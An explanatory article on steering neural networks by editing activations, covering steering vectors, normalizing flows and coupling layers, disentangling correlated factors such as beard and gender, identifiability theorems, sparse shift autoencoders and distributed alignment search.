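# Steering neural networks by editing independent latent factors and activation directions

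## What does it mean to edit a factor inside a neural network?

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a series of arithmetic steps grouped into layers. The weights are the numbers that control these steps. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The list of numbers that a layer produces is called an activation, and it changes with the input. An activation of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so we can describe a network's internal states using distances, angles and directions.

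Researchers can often recover properties of a text from an activation, such as whether a review is favourable, whether a verb is in the past tense, or which language a sentence is in. A factor is a property of this kind that can vary while others stay fixed. Editing a factor means stopping the computation partway, changing the activation so that the factor takes another value, and running the remaining layers on the altered activation. If someone raises the sentiment factor when a language model is halfway through writing a hostile film review, the rest of the review should be friendlier but still about the same film.

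Edits of this sort are called steering. Two older ways to change a model's behaviour are fine-tuning (further training), which alters the weights, and prompting, which alters the input. Steering leaves the weights alone, so removing the edit restores the original model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares all three as ways of adapting a model. It gives steering a good rating for specificity, meaning that a change affects the chosen capability with little spillover into unrelated behaviour, and a mixed rating for whether several changes combine without harmful interactions.

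### Where the edit goes in

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write it as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step that most models apply, the state after layer ℓ is

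h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the starting vector. Each layer makes two contributions. Its attention part moves information from one token's position to another's, and its second part, a small network known as an MLP, transforms each position separately.

The stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer as "reading" by taking weighted sums of the stream's entries and "writing" by adding its result back in. What a layer adds stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

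The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because every layer already adds a vector to it. If a later layer reads the stream's activation h through a weight matrix R, adding a vector v changes that layer's input from Rh to R(h + v) = Rh + Rv. The edit therefore changes the input by Rv. When Rv is zero, the edit has no direct effect on that layer, however long v is.

### Encode, edit, decode

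Factors rarely line up with single entries of an activation. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the weights that touch it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so nothing about the architecture favours one entry as the home of one factor. An editor therefore needs a change of coordinates. Let φ be a map from activations to latent coordinates, one that can run backwards without loss. The general recipe is then:

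1. Encode the activation: z = φ(h).
2. Change one coordinate of z, say the jth, and leave the rest.
3. Decode: h′ = φ⁻¹(z′).
4. Put h′ in the place of h and let the network carry on.

Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, writes this as h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + α·e_j), where α is the size of the change and e_j is the list with a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. Because φ has an exact inverse, setting α to zero returns h itself, so any difference in the output comes from the edit rather than from the translation.

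An experimenter can also set a coordinate to its value from another run, instead of adding an amount to it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside language models, gives an example in which the model is prompted with "17+25=", where adding the units digits carries a one. The experimenter overwrites the coordinates that supposedly hold the carry with their values from "30+47=", where nothing carries. If the guess about those coordinates is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42, because the edit removes the carry without changing the rest of the sum.

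Adding a steering vector is the special case in which φ is linear, that is, multiplication by an invertible matrix W. Then

h′ = W⁻¹(Wh + α·e_j) = h + α·W⁻¹e_j = h + α·v,

where v is the jth column of W⁻¹. The encoding and decoding cancel, and what remains is a fixed vector, the same for every input, times a strength. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, run the argument from the other end. They start from several steering vectors, none of them a combination of the others, and construct a linear map under which moving along the jth vector changes the jth coordinate and nothing else.

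With a curved φ the edit is no longer one fixed vector. Some language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. "One day later" is then a seventh of a turn, and the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday. An encoding with the angle as one of its coordinates can make both moves with the same change to z. (Networks made of reversible steps can supply such maps.)

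Sparse autoencoders fit the recipe with a patch. A sparse autoencoder is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, and its decoder only approximately undoes its encoder. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which uses one to steer the language of a model's answers, adds the reconstruction error back after decoding:

h′ = Dec(z′) + (h − Dec(z)).

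The decoder in a standard sparse autoencoder is linear apart from a constant, so the two decoder terms cancel except for the contribution of the change to z. A fixed change to z therefore again adds a fixed vector to h.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Changing one coordinate of z leaves the other coordinates unchanged by construction, but it may still change other concepts in the model's output. The word "independent" causes confusion here because it has three meanings.

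The goal of editing a factor is independent control over the network's behaviour, which means that the edit changes that factor's concept in the output and no other. Two other properties are easier to check, so they are tempting to use in its place. The first is statistical independence, which is a property of the data. Two factors are statistically independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other, so that their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. The second is orthogonality, which is a geometric property. Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so that their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) is zero.

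A case with two dimensions is enough to pull them apart. Let

h = a·u + b·w, with u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8),

so that a is the strength of one factor and b the strength of the other. The directions are about 53 degrees apart. With a = 2 and b = 1, the state is h = (2.6, 0.8). Suppose a later layer gauges the second factor by taking the dot product of h with w. It gets 2.2. Now raise a by 1, which moves the state to (3.6, 0.8). The same reading gives 2.8. It has gone up by 0.6 although b has not changed. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, works out the general form of this: a dot-product reading returns the wanted strength plus the other factor's strength times the overlap of the two directions, and the extra term is cross-talk.

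A different later layer might read with the weights r = (0, 1.25). These weights recover b, since r·w = 1 and r·u = 0, so the reading is 1 both before and after the edit. The directions and the edit are the same in both cases, but only the second layer is undisturbed, so independent control doesn't require directions at right angles. Nor are right angles enough to guarantee it, because if the second factor has the direction (0, 1), at right angles to u, but the later layer reads with (0.6, 0.8), raising a by 1 still shifts that reading by 0.6. Independent control requires the reading weights for the second factor to have a zero dot product with the direction of the edit.

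*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) formalizes the distinction between a steering vector and a reading. A steering vector is a displacement in activation space, while a reading is a function that takes an activation to a number. Both are stored as lists of d numbers, which makes them easy to confuse, but if one rewrites the activations in new coordinates by a matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av and a reading r becomes the inverse transpose of A times r. Any invertible A leaves the reading's value unchanged but generally changes the angle between two displacements, which has no meaning until someone chooses a rule for measuring lengths and angles. This matters inside attention, where the model multiplies query vectors by key vectors. One can stretch all the queries and compensate in the keys without changing any output, so angles among queries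 are not a property of what the model computes. That stretching does not affect the residual stream, where comparing angles is easier to justify.

Factors can also be statistically independent when their directions are not orthogonal. If two fair coin tosses decide whether a and b are 0 or 1, the factors are independent, even though u and w are still 53 degrees apart. The dot products with u and w are a + 0.6b and 0.6a + b, which have a correlation of 0.88. Anyone who mistook these dot products for the factors would conclude that the factors nearly always move together.

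In the opposite case, the factors lie on perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a = b throughout the data, so each factor fully determines the other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), a paper on testing which concepts matter to a prediction, proves that the amounts of two concepts in an activation can be statistically dependent even when the concept vectors are orthogonal. Raising a alone moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which no input produced. Later layers have only received (0, 0) and (1, 1). A layer that needs b could have learned to read it from the first entry as easily as from the second, so training does not determine how that layer will respond to the edited state.

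### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering with a fixed vector makes sense only if concepts correspond to directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, with the concept's strength given by length along that direction, and combines concepts by adding their vectors. An activation h is then approximately α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where each v is the direction for one concept and each α is that concept's strength, which depends on the input. If the hypothesis holds, adding a multiple of v to h should strengthen the concept in the model's behaviour, and the dot product of h with v should roughly measure how much of the concept is already present. The toy example fits the hypothesis exactly and still has cross-talk, so the hypothesis alone does not guarantee that concepts can be controlled independently.

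*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The circular representation of weekdays is evidence against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because each success concerns one concept in one model. Results also depend a good deal on how the factor is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" instead.

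Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) argues that the linear representation hypothesis conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale like vectors, and that the second claim is the one that matters. A circular feature can then fit the hypothesis, provided that it adds to other features and that greater intensity scales the same point further from zero. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right given the mixed evidence.

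A space with d dimensions also holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and models probably represent many more concepts than that. Far more directions can fit if they are only nearly perpendicular, but their small overlaps add up. Svozil estimates that when k random-like features are active at once, the typical cross-talk on a reading is about √(k/d) of a single feature's strength. For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16. Trained models may not resemble random ones, and vectors for seemingly independent features are generally not perpendicular, according to the course notes in Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*.

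Without independent control, an edit changes more than intended. Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of traits on two-choice questions, working mostly with Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta. Their directions for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.028, where zero is a right angle. Steering short-sightedness up and down still moved the wealth-seeking score, with a typical spread of 0.57. That was only about a quarter less than the spread of 0.78 for wealth-seeking and power-seeking, whose directions had a cosine of 0.73. Some of the remaining effect may be general damage to the model, since the test steered at up to twice the calibrated strength.

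Their main example is a psychotherapy chatbot, which should be warm towards patients without flattering them. Steering against sycophancy cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 85.0% to 46.0%, but it also cut the rate of warm answers from 61.5% to 26.5%. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as good for specificity, which seems generous given this result.

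## How does an invertible encoding let one factor be changed at a time?

Encoding an activation, editing one coordinate and decoding the result requires a nonlinear map φ with an exact inverse. Ordinary neural networks don't qualify because they can map different inputs to the same output, so the output doesn't determine the original input. Researchers working on image generation developed suitable maps, called normalizing flows, mostly between 2014 and 2018. A normalizing flow is a chain of simple invertible steps, trained to transform complicated data so that the result has a simple distribution. Attempts to steer language models with these maps are more recent.

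### Training a flow

To train φ, one needs to know how probable the current φ makes each training example h. The change-of-variables formula gives this:

p(h) = p_Z(φ(h)) · |det(∂φ/∂h)|.

Here p_Z is the simple target distribution for the encodings. The Jacobian matrix ∂φ/∂h contains the rate at which each latent coordinate changes with each entry of h, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which φ stretches volume near h. For example, in one dimension, if φ(h) = 2h, values of h between 1 and 1.1 map to values of z between 2 and 2.2. The same probability is spread over twice the length, so the density of z is half the density of h, and multiplying by 2 recovers the density of h.

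The usual target is a factorised Gaussian, in which each coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and is statistically independent of the others. Taking logarithms gives the quantity that training tries to raise:

log p(h) = −½(z₁² + … + z_d²) + log |det(∂φ/∂h)| + constant.

The first term pulls all the encodings towards zero, so on its own it would reward a φ that shrinks everything to a point. The determinant term penalizes that shrinking, as *NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014) explained when it introduced this design. Neither term refers to any concept that a person might want to edit.

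### The coupling layer

Each step of the flow needs an exact inverse and a determinant that is cheap to compute. For a general matrix with d rows and columns, the cost of the determinant grows as d³, which is billions of operations when d is 2,048. For a triangular matrix the cost only grows as d, because the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, as Fuge (2025), in *Normalizing Flows*, points out. The coupling layer is a step with a triangular Jacobian. It splits its input into two parts, x1 and x2, and computes

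y1 = x1,
y2 = x2·s(x1) + t(x1).

The functions s and t can be neural networks of any complexity, provided that s is never zero. The inverse is

x1 = y1,
x2 = (y2 − t(y1)) / s(y1).

The first part passes through the layer unchanged, so one can run the layer backwards by computing s and t from that part again and undoing the scaling and the shift. This doesn't require inverting s or t.

For example, if both parts are single numbers, with s(x1) = 1 + x1² and t(x1) = x1, the input (2, 3) has scale 5 and shift 2, so its encoding is (2, 17). Adding 5 to y2 gives (2, 22), which decodes to x2 = (22 − 2)/5 = 4, a change of 1. The input (0, 3) has scale 1 and shift 0, so its encoding is also (0, 3). Adding 5 to y2 gives (0, 8), which decodes to x2 = 8, a change of 5. The same step in the encoding therefore changes the activation by an amount that depends on the input.

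The steps in those two cases differ only in length, but an edit to y1 can also produce steps in different directions. Starting from (0, 0), raising y1 by 1 gives the encoding (1, 0), which decodes to (1, −0.5), so x2 falls by 0.5. Starting from (0, 3), the same edit gives (1, 3), which decodes to (1, 1), so x2 falls by 2, and no single steering vector could reproduce both edits.

A single coupling layer leaves x1 unchanged, so a flow stacks several layers and alternates which part stays fixed. The *NICE* paper shows that at least three layers are needed for every entry to influence every other, and its models use four. Inverting the stack means inverting its layers from last to first. The log-determinants of the layers' Jacobians add up to the log-determinant for the whole stack.

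### From NICE to Glow

The layers in *NICE* had only the shift t, with a single rescaling at the end. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) added the learned scale s, which gives the layer above. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) then replaced the fixed reordering of image channels between layers with a learned invertible matrix, so that training also determines how to mix the channels before each split.

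Glow made the idea of editing through a flow widely known. Kingma and Dhariwal trained the model without labels on photographs from a set of 30,000 high-resolution celebrity images. They then used labels such as "smiling" or "blond hair" to separate photographs with an attribute from those without it, and used the difference between the two groups' average encodings as the direction for that attribute. To edit a new face, they encoded it, added a multiple of this direction and decoded the result. Because the labels are used only after training, a new attribute can be added without retraining the model. Kingma and Dhariwal showed example faces as evidence for the edits but did not count how often other attributes also changed.

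Glow encodes the image itself. A flow can't drop any dimensions, so a 256 by 256 pixel colour image has an encoding of 196,608 numbers. OpenAI, which developed Glow, reported that its face model had about 200 million parameters and 600 convolution layers. Applying a flow to an existing network's activation, which might have only 64 numbers, takes much less computation.

### Splitting an activation into concepts

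In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) used an invertible encoding to change one factor at a time. They split a trained image network at a hidden layer, left its weights unchanged, and trained a flow φ to turn the activation h at that layer into an encoding z. Because the flow is exactly invertible, inserting it doesn't affect the network's performance.

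They divided z into blocks of coordinates z₀, z₁, …, z_K, with one block for each concept and one left over, and used the factorised target

p(z) = p(z₀)·p(z₁)·…·p(z_K),

where every block follows a standard Gaussian. Their reason was that a user must be able to modify the factors independently, which they took to imply that the joint density factorises. This treats independent control as if it required statistical independence, which it doesn't.

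The target alone doesn't determine which block holds which concept. Esser and colleagues settled that with pairs of training images that share one concept, such as two photographs of the same animal species. Call the images a and b, and the shared concept F. The model assumes that block F of the second image is close to block F of the first, with a correlation σ that they set to 0.9. It assumes that the other blocks of the second image have nothing to do with those of the first. The loss for a pair is

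‖zᵃ‖² + Σ_{k≠F} ‖z_kᵇ‖² + ‖z_Fᵇ − σ·z_Fᵃ‖² / (1 − σ²) − log|det J(hᵃ)| − log|det J(hᵇ)|,

where J is the Jacobian of φ. Apart from a factor of ½ on the squared terms and a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the pair. The first two terms pull the encodings towards the Gaussian target, and the determinants again prevent collapse. The third term ties block F to the shared concept. With σ at 0.9 its denominator is 0.19, so a mismatch in the shared block counts about five times as much as an equal distance from zero elsewhere. Training averages this loss over pairs for all the concepts.

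No set of pairs covers everything in an activation, but an invertible map must preserve all of it. The block z₀, the residual factor, holds whatever the named concepts don't capture. In animal faces, for example, it held the direction of the animal's gaze.

If collecting pairs is hard, a user can define a concept with two sketches. For roundness, one sketch is made of round curves and the other of angular ones. A style-transfer program then redraws the training images in both styles, producing as many pairs as needed.

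Esser and colleagues fixed the size of each block before training. For each entry of the activation, they measured how strongly its values correlate across the pairs that share a concept. They then summed these correlations for each concept and gave more coordinates to concepts with higher sums. They tested this on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in random colours, with two networks whose activations have 64 entries. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and the other classified the digits.

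| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The change is in the expected direction, since an autoencoder needs colour to reconstruct the image and a digit classifier does not. But the classifier's 11 colour dimensions are weak evidence that it retained any colour information, because the formula for the shares uses exponentials and can give a concept a sizeable block even when the correlation is zero.

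### What the edits did

The simplest edit swaps a block between two images. Using an autoencoder for animal faces, Esser and colleagues combined the species block of one animal with the residual block of another. The decoded image showed an animal of the first species facing the same way as the second animal. On fashion photographs, they transferred one person's appearance to someone in a different pose. On ColorMNIST, they could swap digit, colour and residual separately. These results are example images, so they show that clean swaps happen but not how often.

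*Learning Disentangled Representations via Independent Subspaces* (Awiszus, Ackermann and Rosenhahn, 2019) had already done something similar with an invertible matrix, which split the latents of a face autoencoder into five blocks, for the eyes, eyebrows, mouth, face, and background with hair. Unlike the flow, the matrix was trained together with the autoencoder, so the autoencoder could adapt to it. Swapping blocks transferred single features between faces, and worked best when the two faces had similar jaws and hairlines. When a new hairstyle exposed a forehead that a fringe had hidden, the network failed to fill it in.

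Esser and colleagues also trained flows without any pairs. They drew encodings at random from the Gaussian target and decoded them into images, which turns an autoencoder into an image generator. They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). On the celebrity faces of the CelebA dataset they reached 20.2, against 30.3 for the best of five earlier methods. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10 the score was 45.7 against 55.2, and on handwritten digits 6.4 against 6.7. Images decoded along a straight line between two encodings all looked plausible, whereas those along a straight line between the autoencoder's own latents looked like double exposures. So decoded points land where real activations lie, which is useful for editing. The scores don't measure whether any coordinate corresponds to a concept.

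The experiment closest to steering used the digit classifier, which was about 97% accurate on ColorMNIST. Esser and colleagues took the activation just before the final layer and encoded it. They then changed one block in random steps, with a pull towards zero to keep it in the normal range, and held the others fixed. At each step they decoded the result and ran the final layer on it. The predicted digit kept changing when the digit block moved, but barely changed when the colour block did. In the colour case, the activations also mostly stayed within the cluster for the original digit.

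This is fairly good evidence that the flow had separated a part of the activation that affects the output from a part that doesn't. But the test was about as easy as possible, because the colours were random. They were statistically independent of the digits, so they were no help in classifying them. A harder test used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on animal faces. Editing a greyness factor made little difference to its predictions, while editing a roundness factor often changed the predicted class.

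If a classifier's activation has discarded a face's pose or lighting, an edit to that activation can't be shown as an image, because too little information remains to redraw the face. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) addressed this by training an autoencoder that keeps the whole image, and then a second flow that separates the autoencoder's latents into what the classifier's activation still holds and what the classifier has discarded. They could sample the discarded part, recombine it with the activation and decode the result into a natural-looking picture. A flow of the kind described earlier then split the complete latents into concepts.

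Rombach and colleagues used this to edit hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smile in photographs of faces. They ran a face-recognition network called FaceNet on each face before and after an edit and measured how far its output moved. Changes to gender and glasses moved it most, which suggests that FaceNet may fail to recognize people who have put on glasses. That inference assumes that editing the glasses changes nothing else in the face, because any other change would also add to the distance.

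### The beard that changed the gender

Esser and colleagues trained a flow on CelebA without pairs and, as Kingma and Dhariwal had done, took the difference between the average encodings of faces with and without beards. Moving a face's encoding along this "beardiness" direction added a beard, but in three of their four examples it also changed the person's apparent gender. They attributed this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs.

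The target distribution was factorised, so one might have expected it to keep the two apart. A simplified case shows why it doesn't. Let a be how male a face looks and b how bearded, both following standard bell curves, with a correlation of 0.8. An encoding with a and b as its coordinates would be ideal for editing. But those coordinates are correlated, so they miss the factorised target, and training moves away from them. The following coordinates fit the target perfectly:

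z₁ = a,
z₂ = (b − 0.8a)/0.6.

The coordinates z₁ and z₂ each have variance 1, and decoding gives a = z₁ and b = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. The encoding makes the coordinates independent by mixing the factors, so raising z₁ by 1 with z₂ held fixed makes the face more male by 1 and more bearded by 0.8.

In this arrangement, raising z₂ changes beards without changing a. If a and b exchanged roles, the coordinate for beards would also change gender. Both encodings fit the target equally well, and so does any rotation of them, because the joint distribution of independent standard Gaussians is the same in every direction. The next section discusses whether any method can prove that it has found the right coordinates. The difference of averages doesn't isolate beards either. Faces that are more bearded by 1 are also, on average, more male by 0.8, and the difference of averages combines the two in exactly this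 proportion, whichever rotation training arrived at.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. Suppose the true factors are correlated and a smooth invertible map takes their distribution to a factorised target. Then a model can match the data perfectly only if its coordinates mix the factors. A model with one coordinate per factor would generate every combination of factors, including bearded women, and so would assign probability to images that the data don't contain.

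Träuble and colleagues' experiments with 4,260 models suggest the same thing. The models were variational autoencoders, which also use a factorised target but are only approximately invertible. Some were trained on images of an object whose size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. In the best of 180 models trained on such images, as judged by a standard score for separating factors, two coordinates each mixed size and angle. One followed the line along which size and angle vary together, and the other ran across that line.

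Correlated factors are hard to separate even with labelled pairs. Two bearded faces are almost always both male, so a pair that shares the beard usually shares the gender too, but the loss assumes that all the other blocks are unrelated. When Esser and colleagues trained separate blocks for gender and beard, a plot of one against the other had an empty corner where bearded women would have been, which shows that the blocks were still dependent. An edit into that corner produces an activation unlike any that the rest of the network was trained on. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) reports that even full labels are not enough, because correlated factors can't be put in statistically independent parts of an encoding without losing information about them.

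That paper instead proposes conditional independence, which requires the parts to be independent only once the labels are known. *PluGeN* (Wołczyk, Proszewska and colleagues, 2021) applies this principle in a flow attached to image generators whose weights stay fixed. The flow gives each labelled attribute one coordinate, centred on 1 when the attribute is present and on −1 when it is absent. The coordinates for "male" and "beard" can then be as correlated as the labels are, without any penalty, and a user can still set them separately.

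This helped with the case that had failed, a woman with a beard. In tests by Wołczyk and colleagues, PluGeN made this edit successfully 59% of the time, against 33% and 31% for two other methods. The true rate may be higher, because the classifier that judged the edits was also trained on CelebA and might treat a beard as a sign of a man. Over all 20 combinations tested, however, PluGeN averaged 69%, about the same as the other methods' 70% and 67%. It did worse than both on some common combinations, such as men without makeup, where it succeeded 72% of the time against 92% and 96%.

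Other remedies also use information beyond the images' own statistics. Träuble and colleagues corrected a trained model with a few labels. They also avoided the mixing during training by using pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require the factors to be independent. It rewards a model for parts that combine into valid images under rules the designers set in advance. When its developers introduced correlations between up to three pairs of factors in a dataset of simple shapes, a standard score for separation fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80.

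## Can an encoding be shown to have found the network's real factors?

An encoding can fit its training target perfectly and still mix two concepts, as the one for beards and gender did. Anyone who claims that a coordinate is the network's sentiment factor therefore needs a reason to rule out other sets of coordinates that fit equally well. Factors are identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set of them. The usual definition ignores differences in the factors' order or scale.

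### Why a good fit can't choose the axes

Suppose an activation holds two independent factors, sentiment a and formality b, each following a standard bell curve. Suppose also that a flow φ recovers them exactly, so that its encoding is (a, b). Now rotate the encoding by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (a + b)/√2,
z₂ = (b − a)/√2.

Rotation changes neither part of a flow's training objective. The sum of squares stays the same because z₁² + z₂² = a² + b², and the determinant stays the same because rotation doesn't stretch anything. Both encodings therefore give every training example exactly the same probability, so more data won't help to choose between them. But they behave very differently when edited, since raising z₁ by 1 raises both sentiment and formality by 0.71.

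If a and b were spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead of being Gaussian, the points (a, b) would fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would give a diamond. The rotated coordinates z₁ and z₂ would be dependent, because z₂ has to be zero when z₁ is at its extreme. So the shape of the data reveals the right axes. Comon proved in 1994 that if independent factors are mixed linearly and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine the factors up to order and scale. The method for recovering them is called independent component analysis.

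This guarantee does not hold for curved maps. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the nonlinear version of the problem has infinitely many solutions, and they gave a recipe for constructing one from any data. The recipe keeps the first entry of each data point, replaces the second with its rank among points that have the same first entry, replaces the third with its rank among points that share the first two, and so on. Each new coordinate is independent of the ones before it, whatever factors produced the data. Taking the entries in a different order generally gives a different solution. For two correlated bell curves, the recipe gives the beard coordinate (b − 0.8a)/0.6, apart from a change of scale.

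Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any factorised distribution over two or more latent coordinates, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. For the square, one such map stretches each side until it follows a bell curve, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching. The points still fill the same square evenly, but both coordinates now mix the two factors. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish this encoding from the original.

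The theorem covers methods that have to work for any data. Real data might have structure that favours the right axes, so Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 variational autoencoders on images with known factors. They used six methods, seven datasets, six settings per method and 50 random seeds for each combination. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

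The good models were also hard to pick out afterwards, because scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relationship with separation. Settings that had done well on one dataset and measure did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when tested with a new seed on the same dataset and measure. When both the dataset and the measure could change, this fell to 54.9%, little better than chance. These were small image models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for language models, but the theorem doesn't depend on size.

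### What pairs of examples add

Locatello and colleagues suggested looking for extra information, such as groups of examples that share a factor, the order of frames in a video, or the results of interacting with the data's source. The pairs that Esser and colleagues used to train their flow are an example.

Comparing pairs of texts can distinguish the right encoding from the rotated one, even though both fit the individual texts equally well. If two texts differ only in sentiment, by 2 units, the change is (2, 0) in the right coordinates and (1.41, −1.41) in the rotated ones. Two coordinates change instead of one, and the sum of the absolute changes rises from 2 to 2.83. We can therefore reject the rotated encoding if we prefer encodings in which few coordinates change within a pair.

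*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) builds a method for language models on this preference. Nobody has to label the pairs or say which concepts differ. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The description, colour and texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same.

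The method works on the difference between the two activations. If concepts add linearly, an activation is h = Ac, where c lists the strengths of the concepts and the columns of A are their directions. The difference is then Δh = AΔc. Concepts that have the same strength in both texts drop out, which is useful because a model may represent many more concepts than its activation has dimensions. A linear encoder estimates Δc from Δh, and a linear decoder reconstructs Δh from that estimate. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while limiting how many entries of the estimate are nonzero on average.

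Joshi and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the true concept directions, up to order and scale, if four conditions hold:

- The model represents the concepts linearly.
- None of the directions for the concepts that vary within pairs is a combination of the others. There can therefore be at most as many of these concepts as the activation has dimensions.
- The changes, taken over all the pairs, cover every combination of those concepts. (In mathematical terms, they span the whole space.)
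- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one and leave the other alone. The sizes of the changes also have to vary continuously.

The proof starts without the limit on nonzero entries. Perfect reconstruction alone determines the concepts up to an invertible matrix, which could mix them. But any matrix that mixes them increases the average number of nonzero entries, so if the limit equals the true average, only the unmixed solution satisfies it.

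This allows concepts to be correlated, as long as they sometimes change separately. It couldn't separate beards from gender if the two changed together in every pair. The proof also assumes that one knows how many concepts vary and how many change in a typical pair. Joshi and colleagues don't know either number for ordinary text, and they limit the total size of the changes rather than their number, because a count is hard to optimize.

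They tested the method on the final-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They scored each encoding by how strongly its coordinates correlate with the concept labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares the method with Gemma Scope, a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders for the same model, and with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
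|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large on word pairs built to have a known set of concepts, but negligible on refusal and truthfulness. I think this supports the theorem where its conditions hold, and suggests that they hold less well for ordinary text.

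Better identification of concepts also does not always mean better steering. Joshi and colleagues measured steering accuracy as the cosine between a predicted steering vector and the real difference between two activations. Methods with better identification scores generally steered more accurately. Vectors for switching from English to French, learned from words about occupations, also transferred well to words for household objects. But when the researchers gave the encoder more coordinates than there were concepts, the identification score fell substantially while steering accuracy rose.

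### Swapping a variable between two runs

A perfect account of the factors in an activation could still include some that the later layers ignore. To find out which factors the network uses, researchers intervene on the activation and observe how the output changes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a widely used method for doing this.

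The experimenter first guesses the algorithm that the network follows, including its intermediate variables, then searches for a rotation of the activation that gives each variable its own block of coordinates. Each test uses two inputs, a base and a source, and makes the same kind of swap as in the example of carrying a one. The experimenter rotates both activations, replaces one variable's block in the base with the source's block, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. Making the corresponding swap in the algorithm gives the output that the network should produce.

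Interchange-intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps for which the outputs agree. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to raise this accuracy while the network's weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. It rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers and outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. If the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1, giving the base the source's value of p should change the output to "true".

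The base's hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's are (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If we first rotate back by 20 degrees, the activations become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28) and sums to 1.88, so the network correctly answers "true". So p has its own coordinate, but that coordinate isn't either of the hidden numbers.

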